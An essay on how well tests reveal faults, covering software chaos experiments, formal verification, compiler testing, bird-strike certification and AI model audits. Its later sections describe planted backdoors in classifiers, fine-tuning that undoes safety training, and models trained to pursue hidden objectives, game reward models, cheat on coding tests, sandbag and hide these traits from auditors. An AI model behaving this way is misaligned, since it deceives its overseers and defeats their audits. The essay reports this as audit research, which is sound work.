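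Netflix does this on the live system because its engineers can't reproduce all of it in a laboratory, and artificial customers don't behave quite like real ones. Experimenting in production seems to get less attention outside Netflix. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, reports that few sources dealt with it.

Some of the results taught the engineers things about Netflix they hadn't known. A few services turned out to matter more to customers than their owners had intended. In another experiment, engineers delayed the replies from one service by about 900 milliseconds. Programs that call a service keep a pool of threads, ten by default, and each thread can wait for one reply at a time. If a reply takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second, but at 900 milliseconds they can handle only 11. The program in the experiment ran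 out of free threads and for a while gave every caller a default answer. The engineers could fix this by making the program give up on slow replies sooner. The fault came from the combination of the waiting time and the pool size, so checking either setting alone might not have revealed it.

The method can miss serious failures. Suppose each group starts 10,000 videos. The two totals will typically differ by about 140 by chance alone. If one brand of television, used for 0.1% of viewing, stopped working, the total would drop by only ten. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues could have put more owners of rare devices into the experiments, but were reluctant to expose those customers to more risk.

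The kind of fault matters too. In one experiment, Netflix's system coped well when a service returned errors. Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The engineers' tool couldn't imitate that fault, so the earlier experiment gave little information about how the system would handle it.

The engineers also found some mismatched time limits without running an experiment. To plan the experiments, they gathered each program's settings in one display, and saw that some programs would stop waiting for a reply before the component they relied on had finished trying. In one example, the program would wait one second, but the component could keep trying for four.

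### The code that runs when something goes wrong

Programmers write a lot of code for situations that rarely occur, such as a full disk or a lost connection. Deliberately causing these situations can expose mistakes that years of normal use have not revealed. To measure how much such mistakes matter, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. The failures came from five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

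In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could easily have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. These included the 35% in which the mistake was trivial: the handler was empty, only logged a message, shut down the whole system for too broad a class of errors, or still contained a programmer's note to finish it later. In the other 23%, the handler was so wrong that running each line once, or reading it carefully, would have exposed the fault.

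Yet these systems had already gone through thorough testing, including random fault injection. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of all 198 failures needed more than one event to trigger them, and in 88% of those the order mattered. With 100 possible events, there are 970,200 ordered sequences of three different ones, so a tester working from outside may never hit the right sequence. A tester working from the inside can skip the sequence by giving the error directly to the code that handles it.

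The 58% comes from only 48 failures, so the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Hindsight also makes it easier to say which test would have caught a failure. Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by writing a tool that looks for the trivial mistakes. In nine systems, it found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these findings. However, the tool reads the code without running it. The study strongly supports testing error handlers, but it gives less support to the idea that breaking a system is the best way to understand it, since many of these faults were visible "even without an understanding of the software design".

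Some faults are much harder to trigger. An outage that began at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, on the night of 19 October 2025 disrupted DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. AWS traced the outage to a "latent race condition" in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address system. This kind of fault stays hidden until events happen in an unlucky order.

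Amazon runs several copies of the program that updates these addresses, so the work continues if one copy fails. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then had a long delay. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then applied its outdated plan, and the clean-up deleted that plan. This left an empty address record, which the automation could not repair. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, the race involved three copies and unusual delays in acquiring a lock.

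According to the timeline that the blogger Vonng compiled from Amazon's report, the database's errors lasted nearly three hours and the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half. InfoQ (2025) reports that customers also had trouble starting new virtual servers.

In 2017, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues had named Amazon among the companies using similar experiments, but any drills it ran had not led it to remove this fault. Switching off one copy would probably have caused no trouble, because the others could take over. The outage required one copy to be running slowly while another worked quickly and cleaned up at the wrong moment. This race could not have happened with only one copy, so the extra copies, a precaution against one copy failing, had made the outage possible.

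### The Donkey Kong transistor

Testers can break every part of a system in turn and still misunderstand it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Commodore computers. Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. To find out whether such methods work, Jonas and Kording tried them on a machine that engineers already understand completely.

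Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which made it possible to simulate all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and recorded whether each game still started.

Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. If these counts cover the whole chip, the other 385 transistors were necessary for one or two of the games. Some were necessary for only one, so a tester might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

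Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs for any program, such as adding two numbers. One of the three games may need a particular circuit while it starts when the other two don't, but a fourth game might also need that circuit, and so might Space Invaders a minute later. The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect aren't necessarily useless either, because the test covered only the start of each game, with nobody playing.

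The same mistake is easy to make with a lift. Suppose four wires in the controller carry the destination floor number in binary, standing for 8, 4, 2 and 1. A tester cuts the 8 wire and tries trips to floors 3, 5 and 9. Only the trip to floor 9 fails, so she labels it the ninth-floor wire. But the lift also needs this wire to reach floors 8 and 10.

Watching the intact chip didn't help much either. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though none directly controlled it. Other methods detected real signals, such as the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step. But no method revealed what engineering students learn about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using modules built from simpler circuits.

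One objection is that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. In The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly*, the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux points out that a 6502 does one thing at a time while a brain does many at once. Jonas accepted the point. The objection matters to neuroscientists, but it doesn't make the method any better for understanding machines.

### Breaking things with a guess in mind

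A better reply is that the experiment had no hypothesis to test. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that an engineer trying to copy the machine would first study what the chip has to do during play. She might record how the figures on the screen move, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick. She would then ask how the chip produces each of these behaviors, and only after that examine particular parts.

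The lift tester would also learn more if she had a guess about the design. With the 8 wire cut, a call to floor 9 sends the car to floor 1. The difference of exactly eight suggests that the wires carry the floor number in binary. If so, a call to floor 10 should now send the car to floor 2. After she repairs the 8 wire and cuts the 4 wire, a call to floor 7 should send it to floor 3, while floors 8 to 10 should work normally. If the controller instead had a separate wire for each floor, each cut would affect only one floor. Two cuts and a few trips could therefore distinguish the two designs, provided she records where the car goes and not just whether it reaches the right floor.

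Jonas and Kording agree with much of this. They write that a guess at the right structure would be reasonably easy to test, and that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one calculation. Finding the right guess is difficult because a complicated system allows an enormous number of possible structures.

Krakauer and colleagues also deny that knowing how to change a behaviour amounts to understanding it, which seems to conflict with Woodward. Thousands of correct answers to what-if questions didn't explain how the chip worked, which seems to support them, but those answers covered only whether one of three games would start with one transistor removed. Someone who knows that a group of transistors adds two numbers can predict what will happen without it in any program, including those not yet written. By Woodward's standard, that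 is a much better explanation than a list of results.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests stimulating parts instead of removing them. A tester could apply voltages to a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same for a small group. A logic gate with two inputs has only four input combinations, and trying them all shows which operation it performs. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and a carry has 131,072, which a computer can also try quickly. The tester could then work up from such modules to the whole chip, but she would need access to the inside and a way to tell where one module ends and the next begins. Benster admits that nobody knows whether the brain divides into such modules.

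### Parts that cover for one another

Removing one part at a time is especially misleading when another part can take over. Suppose a lift has two brakes, either of which can hold the car. If a tester disconnects each brake in turn, leaving the other connected, nothing happens. She might conclude that the lift needs neither brake, although the car would fall if both were disconnected. A tester could make the same mistake with Netflix's bookmarks service. When it fails, other programs start the film from the beginning, so the number of videos that customers start hardly changes.

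The remedy is to remove parts in combination. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives each part its average contribution. The tester imagines adding the parts in some order and notes how much the performance improves when she adds part i:

contribution of i = v(S with i) − v(S)

Here S is the set of parts already present and v is how well the system works with them. She then averages over all possible orders. For the brakes, v is 1 if the car holds and 0 if it falls. The brake added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

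Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two methods on a very small network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player. When they removed one neuron at a time, removing neuron 0 did hardly any harm, even though this also removed its eleven connections, including a loop from the neuron back to itself. But cutting that loop alone did more harm than cutting any other single connection.

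Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, and neuron 0 ranked as the most influential. The method also reversed some other findings. Single removals had suggested that two neurons were reducing the network's performance, but combined removals suggested that a different one was. In a few pairs, damaging the second part restored behaviour that damage to the first had disrupted, so a tester who stopped after the first break would have called the first part essential.

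There are soon too many combinations to try them all. The 6502's transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, and the number of possible sets of transistors has more than a thousand digits. Testers can try a sample of combinations, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, but they may miss a rare one that matters. A Shapley value also measures only how much a part contributes to a chosen result. A tester who chose "Donkey Kong starts" as the result could still mistake part of an adder for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Fakhar and Hilgetag learned from their ranking that neuron 0 was important, but they had to study the network's internal mechanisms to find out what it did. They traced the most critical contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

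## The view that only knowledge of the inside can settle the matter

Dijkstra concluded that people should stop treating his multiplier as a black box, and many engineers still hold that no one can know whether faults remain in a system without examining its inside. Some want a mathematical proof, while others, especially people who audit AI models, want access to the weights and training records.

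### How a proof covers every case

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. Suppose the specification says that the lift's motor never runs while the door sensor reports open doors. The controller relies on its own record of the doors, so the engineer tries to prove that this record always agrees with the latest report the controller has read from the sensor. She shows that the two agree when the controller starts. She then shows, for each instruction in the program, that if they agree before it runs, they still agree afterwards. They therefore agree however many instructions run and whatever buttons people press, so nobody has to test the possible sequences one by one.

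With the faulty controller, she couldn't complete the proof for the instruction that stores a request. That instruction writes to the next place in the list, which after sixteen requests is the door record. She would learn from getting stuck there where to put the missing check.

Two years before Butler and Finelli published their million-year estimate, Butler and another NASA engineer had suggested using proofs to avoid such tests. Johnson and Butler (1991), in *Design for Validation*, gave the example of a flight computer with two processors, which switches to one when the other fails. Its probability of failing during a flight is roughly

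(λt)² + 2λt(1 − C)

where λ is the failure rate of one processor, t is the length of the flight, and C is the fraction of first failures that the computer survives. Their figures imply that each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the computer may fail at most twice in a million flights, C must be at least 0.9995. Engineers would have to inject about 20,000 faults to measure C that precisely, which takes two weeks at one fault a minute.

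Johnson and Butler accepted a two-week measurement, but stricter requirements soon make such measurements impractical. In their second example, five processors vote on each result and the computer is allowed to fail only once in a billion flights. C must then exceed 0.9999982, and measuring it would take more than a million injected faults and almost two years. They would instead design the computer so that no single fault can make it fail, prove that the design has this property, and set C to exactly 1.

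After that, they assume in their calculations that the design contains no errors. Yet they admit that a proof can't reduce the probability of a design fault to zero. The axioms may be wrong, the requirements may be incomplete, or the program that checks the proof may be faulty. The proof also has to stop somewhere, and they suggest stopping at components such as logic gates, whose behaviour engineers must establish by experiment.

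### Random programs against a proved compiler

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in the compiler can make a correct program faulty. Most compiler developers rely on testing, but the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, had proved that large parts of it translate correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the same stress test on CompCert and its unproved competitors.

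Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. The method requires each program to have only one meaning, which is hard to ensure because the C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined. The comparison would also miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had often failed on the same inputs, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

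In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which first reads the program and which the proof didn't cover. One of them made a program evaluate −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1, apparently because CompCert had treated the −1 as a huge positive number.

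Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in one instruction. CompCert tried to put −44,432 in that field, which doesn't fit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues ran tests on the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster, although they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested.

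Testing and repair also greatly improved the unproved compilers. In a trial with a million random programs, version 2.4 of the LLVM compiler mistranslated 7.5% of them. Version 2.8, by which time LLVM's developers had fixed many bugs found with Csmith, mistranslated only about two in a million. However, both this result and CompCert's clean record apply only to the kinds of program that Csmith generated at the time, which had no text strings, recursion or fractional numbers. CompCert's proof covers every program that the proved part accepts, including those that Csmith would never generate.

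One piece of inside information, how much of the code the tests ran, would have misled the testers. Programmers often judge a set of tests this way. Adding Csmith's random programs to the standard tests for LLVM and GCC, another widely used compiler, hardly increased the amount of code run. By that measure, the random programs would have seemed almost worthless, yet they exposed bugs that the standard tests had missed.

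### The bugs around the proof

CompCert's bugs were at the boundary between what had been proved and what had not. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even if machines crash or messages are lost. The rules for keeping them consistent, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly, but the developers had proved that their programs follow them.

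Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and disturbing the systems' networks and disks. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disks and users | 11 | Chapar applied an old update again if the network delivered it twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the program checking the proof had crashed |
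| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Johnson and Butler had listed these dangers 26 years earlier. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message reliably, but the program used one that can lose or repeat messages. The bug in IronFleet's build tool could let a program pass even if it contained a false claim. None of the bugs came from the core of the proof checkers, the part that does the reasoning.

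The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded repeated requests. The altered program still passed the proof check. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't require the program to discard repeated requests. They had proved what they set out to prove, but a user who expected this protection could still have lost money, for instance if a bank's system carried out the same payment twice.

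The absence of known protocol bugs in the proved systems is impressive because unproved systems do have them. The researchers went through a year of bug reports for four unproved systems and collected 555 bugs. Only 12 were protocol bugs, so proofs of the protocols alone would have prevented about 2% of the total, while 390 were in data storage and management tools. Fonseca and colleagues warn against directly comparing the bug counts of the proved and unproved systems, since the unproved ones had far more features and users.

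The bugs in the proved systems suggest dividing the work between proof and testing. The connecting code and the specifications came to only a few hundred lines, so testers could concentrate on them. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests that finds 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of these tests run the connecting code without the proved part and simulate lost, repeated or reordered messages. Passing the tests doesn't prove the assumptions hold, so Dijkstra's dictum still applies, but there is much less to test.

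They also tested a specification by deliberately breaking the program, much as in mutation testing. Their tool makes random changes to the code and reruns the proof check. If the check still passes after a change that removes an important function, the specification never required that function. The tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to rediscover the gap in IronFleet's specification, depending on which part of the program the researchers had it change.

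### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Nobody can write a complete specification for a chatbot the way CompCert's developers did for a compiler. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues nevertheless proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers aim for guarantees about AI systems. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, called a world model, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of causing a certain harm.

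For the lift, the world model would describe how the car, the doors and the brakes move. For an AI system that recommends medicines, it would have to describe the human body and how patients follow advice. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the models and proofs, which would make them easier to produce. But a valid proof based on a wrong world model would guarantee nothing about real patients, and someone would still have to check whether the model is right.

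Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to support such strong guarantees. The bugs in the formally verified distributed systems support his objection. A computer network is much simpler than a patient, yet Chapar's proof still relied on a false assumption about the network.

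The idea looks more practical for narrow tasks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple that considered uses such as balancing electricity grids. One of its ideas is a gatekeeper that checks an AI system's proposed actions before they take effect. A simple version for the lift could be a separate switch that cuts the motor's power whenever the doors are open. An engineer could prove that the switch works, or test every one of its few input combinations, without knowing what is inside the sealed controller. The switch would prevent one kind of accident, but it wouldn't stop the controller from stranding people between floors.

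### A flaw that black-box tests can't find

The faults so far were accidents, but a dishonest maker can deliberately choose a fault that testers won't find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding on loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden way to change the program's decisions. It can then charge applicants to learn which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, to make sure the program approves the loan.

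Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can do this with any classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories. With a secret key, the company can slightly alter any input to get the decision it wants. Without the key, no efficient black-box test can distinguish the program from one built honestly, or even find a single input on which the two differ. A test is efficient if its computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out trying every possible input, but that would take far too long for any classifier of realistic size.

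The proof assumes that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most modern cryptography depends on it. If it is true, a clean result from the bank's tests has practically zero severity for the claim that the program has no backdoor, however many the bank runs. The same tests can still be severe for the claim that the program is accurate on ordinary applications.

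The theorem shows what a malicious trainer could do, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model has a backdoor. It also does not show that accidental faults are hard to find, since nobody designed them to escape detection.

The theorem seems to be a strong argument for looking inside, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from people who can read the program. But they also proved a result that counts against relying on inspection. For two simple ways of training a classifier, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects, even one given all the weights and the training data. The company can follow the agreed training method exactly and tamper only with the random numbers that the method uses. This proof rests on further cryptographic assumptions and covers only small networks with one hidden layer. The researchers left open whether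 such a backdoor could survive the long training that most modern networks go through.

In those cases, the bank would need to control how the program was made. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company had trained the program as agreed. These measures don't help if the bank also depends on the company to choose the training method.

The bank might also disable a backdoor without detecting it. If it adds random noise to each application and averages the program's decisions, small alterations make little difference. The noise must be larger than the company's alterations, but too much noise makes the decisions worse. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed that backdoors can sometimes be provably removed if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern.

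### What auditors could do with more access

By early 2024, outside auditors of leading AI models mostly had only black-box access. Google had argued in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) rejected this claim as unsubstantiated. It called for auditors to have white-box access, including permission to train the model further, and "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

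One reason is that white-box access makes attacks more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use this to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. A black-box attacker has to estimate these effects from many trials. The advantage is clearest for images, which can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes a whole word or part of a word at a time. Casper and colleagues admit that some black-box attacks on language models work as well as white-box ones. Attackers can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then use it on one whose weights are private. This has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

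Further training can expose abilities that a model's refusals normally hide. In one experiment that Spelda and Stritecky cite, training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safety training and recovered its harmful abilities. A black-box auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to reveal it. This distinction matters a great deal if the company plans to publish the weights or if somebody might steal them.

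Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that would be hard to find from a system's behaviour or weights. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, defends black-box tests as the minimum for every audit because they show how the actual system behaves and work whatever its design. This is compatible with the paper by Casper and colleagues, who want to add to black-box tests. Much of what they propose amounts to better stress tests, since an attack designed using the model's weights still proves nothing unless it makes the model fail.

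Reading the model's internal signals is different because it might show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If nobody could tell from those signals whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't flatter users this way. But a language model has to register what users tell it to answer them, so its signals will usually contain this information. The auditor then has to find out what the model does with the information, which is much harder.

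Casper and colleagues accept that nobody can yet analyse a whole large model thoroughly. Jonas and Kording had complete access to a chip with only 3,510 transistors, and their methods still didn't reveal how it worked.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared different kinds of access to a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from the program that rated its answers during training, even where this made the answers worse. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes that didn't need any, because it had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

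The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective, and the one team that had neither did not. This fits the view that auditors need access to the inside, but four teams is a small sample. If every team had been equally likely to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one without access. The result also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, since every successful team had both.

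Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated such audits on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. The agent, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each version with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

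| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes openings of texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writes what a user might say next, with a helper's prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper chooses the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing internal signals to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

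The three best tools were black-box. Ordinary customers may not be able to use them, because many chat services don't let users write the model's half of the conversation. Having the model write the user's messages worked surprisingly well. One version of the model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everybody else normally. When it wrote users' messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

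White-box tools helped in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the versions their behaviour through documents describing it, and the other half through sample conversations. They trained the versions not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. With the milder training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions taught through documents, but left it at about 34% on those taught through conversations. With the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

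The agent often failed to use what the tools revealed. One of the models it investigated cheated on programming tasks by writing programs that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool that splits internal signals into recognisable features showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed up the clue, so the benchmark partly measures the skill of the agent, which is a small AI model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools.

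The attempt to make the models more honest failed for another reason. It led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those faults.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result for white-box methods. The researchers catalogued features shared by a group of reference models, removed these from the internal signals of the audited model, and looked at what was left. In one test the model secretly promoted an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and features about mousse cakes stood out. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the ranking was based on comparing conversations where the objective was visible with ones where it wasn't. An auditor who already had those conversations could have found the objective by reading them.

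Blind audits are harder, particularly when some of the models are harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors couldn't reliably tell models that were hiding their abilities from honest ones. A method that looks for signs of deception in the internal signals did better than the black-box methods. But the people who prepared the models had given some of them harmless habits, such as using double negatives, which set off false alarms.

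AuditBench can measure only the detection rate, because all 56 of its models contain a hidden behavior and the agent is not penalized for nine wrong guesses. Auditors therefore need to try white-box tools on harmless models as well as on positive controls.

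## Whether the test resembles real use

People usually test one thing to learn about another. Engineers break a test wing to learn about the wings that will carry passengers, and auditors question an AI model for a week to learn how it will later answer millions of people. To apply the result, somebody has to judge that the test resembles the later use in the ways that matter. Since the 1980s, sociologists of technology have argued that this judgement can always be disputed.

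### Missiles that flew west

Donald MacKenzie's *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989) examines why Americans believed that their nuclear missiles were accurate. The US Air Force fired test missiles from California at the Kwajalein atoll in the Marshall Islands, about 7,500 km away, and measured how far from the target the dummy warheads fell. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics asked whether small differences in gravity along that route would push every warhead off target in the same direction. They also doubted that crews in a crisis would do as well as crews who had prepared for a test. Supporters replied that they had mapped the gravity and that the guidance system works by the same physics in every direction. Neither side could test the wartime route, because that would have meant firing a missile at the Soviet Union.

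People's views on missile accuracy often followed their interests. Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers, made doubts about it an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to a reading group's notes, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). MacKenzie found that the engineers who built guidance systems also had doubts, because they knew the weak points. The people in between, who managed or used the missiles without having built them, were the most confident.

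According to Marres and Stark (2020) in *Put to the Test*, his point was that neither logic nor reality is enough to explain why people accept most test results. People also rely on conventions, shared by recognised experts, about what counts as an adequate test. He did not conclude that the missiles were inaccurate.

Harry Collins had found a similar difficulty in physics. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, but other physicists couldn't reproduce his results. To know whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to find, but they needed a good detector to learn that. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Weber's critics tried to escape it by sending electrical pulses of known strength into their detectors as a positive control. This helped only if a gravitational wave would affect a detector in the same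 way as a pulse, and physicists had to judge that similarity too.

Trevor Pinch applied these ideas to engineering in 1993. He argued that engineers project test results onto real use, and that this depends on accepting that the test and real use are similar. One example he used was the space shuttle Challenger. By January 1986, shuttles had returned safely from 24 flights, but none had launched with booster-rocket joints colder than 53 °F (12 °C). The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen"* reports that Challenger sat in weather of about 20 °F (−7 °C) before the launch, far outside the range for which the boosters were designed. A booster engineer urged NASA not to launch, but NASA went ahead. Hot gas leaked through a rubber seal, and all seven astronauts died.

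People disagreed about whether the earlier flights were a guide to this one, but those who doubted it had better evidence. The boosters' manufacturer had already compressed pieces of the seal and measured how quickly they sprang back. At 100 °F the seal kept contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A cheap laboratory test had therefore already examined the effect of temperature, the difference between this flight and the earlier ones that turned out to be fatal.

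### Four pounds of chicken

Regulators who write the rules for a test have to decide how closely it should imitate real use. John Downer, who studies aviation regulation, describes an example in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009). Before the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new jet engine, engineers mount it on an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing speed and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon.

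| Birds | The engine fails if |
|---|---|
| One of 4 lb (1.8 kg), or 8 lb for very large engines | It breaks up, catches fire, throws blade fragments through its casing, or won't shut down afterwards |
| Eight of 1.5 lb (0.7 kg), in quick succession | Any of these happens, it loses more than 25% of its output, or it fails within five minutes |
| Sixteen of 3 oz (85 g), in quick succession | The same as for the eight birds |

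The FAA still has to interpret the results. If two birds hit the same fan blade and the engine fails, the FAA may call this unrepresentative and allow another test. An engine that survives may have to repeat the test if the birds missed the intended spots.

The rules specify the birds' weight but not their species. Engineers often use chickens because they are cheap and easy to get, although airliners seldom hit chickens in flight. In 2004, a cormorant heavily damaged an American Airlines engine, and the airline's spokesperson described cormorants as meatier and bonier than other birds. Engineers have found that small differences in a bird's volume or density can change its "slice mass", roughly the amount each blade cuts off, and so the damage it does.

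A flock can also contain far more birds than the sixteen small ones used in the test. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. Downer notes that the required tests include no volleys of large birds, although geese and swans fly in flocks. Manufacturers can do more than the rules require. In a test described in Discover's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, Now It's Just a Plane*, General Electric fired four thawed geese at its GEnx engine at 205 miles an hour, and none of the front fan blades broke.

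Making the test more realistic can make it harder to repeat. No two geese are identical, and a real flock would hit the engine differently each time. Some manufacturers and researchers are developing artificial birds, which would make tests more consistent but even less like a collision with a real bird. Supporters of artificial birds can reply that the chickens used in tests are also imperfect substitutes for geese.

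Downer concludes that an "unbridgeable" gap separates the laboratory from the world. He cites US Airways flight 1549, which came down in the Hudson River in January 2009 after Canada geese damaged both engines. Everyone survived. But an engine can pass the large-bird test even if it stops, provided that it stops safely, so the accident doesn't show that the test result was wrong. A pass doesn't imply that an airliner would keep flying after geese had hit both engines. Downer accepts that engines able to survive any flock of geese would be too inefficient, and that a rare forced landing is probably a reasonable trade-off.

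Some of the disputes also look easier to settle than Downer suggests when he argues that they end in assumptions nobody can test. The cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, about the speed of an aircraft at takeoff or landing, but airliners may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA maintains that 200 knots puts more stress on the critical part of the blade, while the Air Line Pilots Association calls this an unproven assumption. Engineers could try both speeds and measure the stresses, since the US Air Force has a cannon that fires a four-pound bird at more than 1,000 miles an hour. The tests could wreck several very expensive engines, which is a good practical reason not to run them often.

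### Missile defence in front of an audience

Some tests are also meant to persuade the public. In 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train at 100 miles an hour into a flask used to transport spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask stayed sealed, but Greenpeace disputed whether the flask and the crash were typical. Collins called such events public experiments, though he thought this one was a demonstration because its organisers were confident of the result and wanted the audience to see it.

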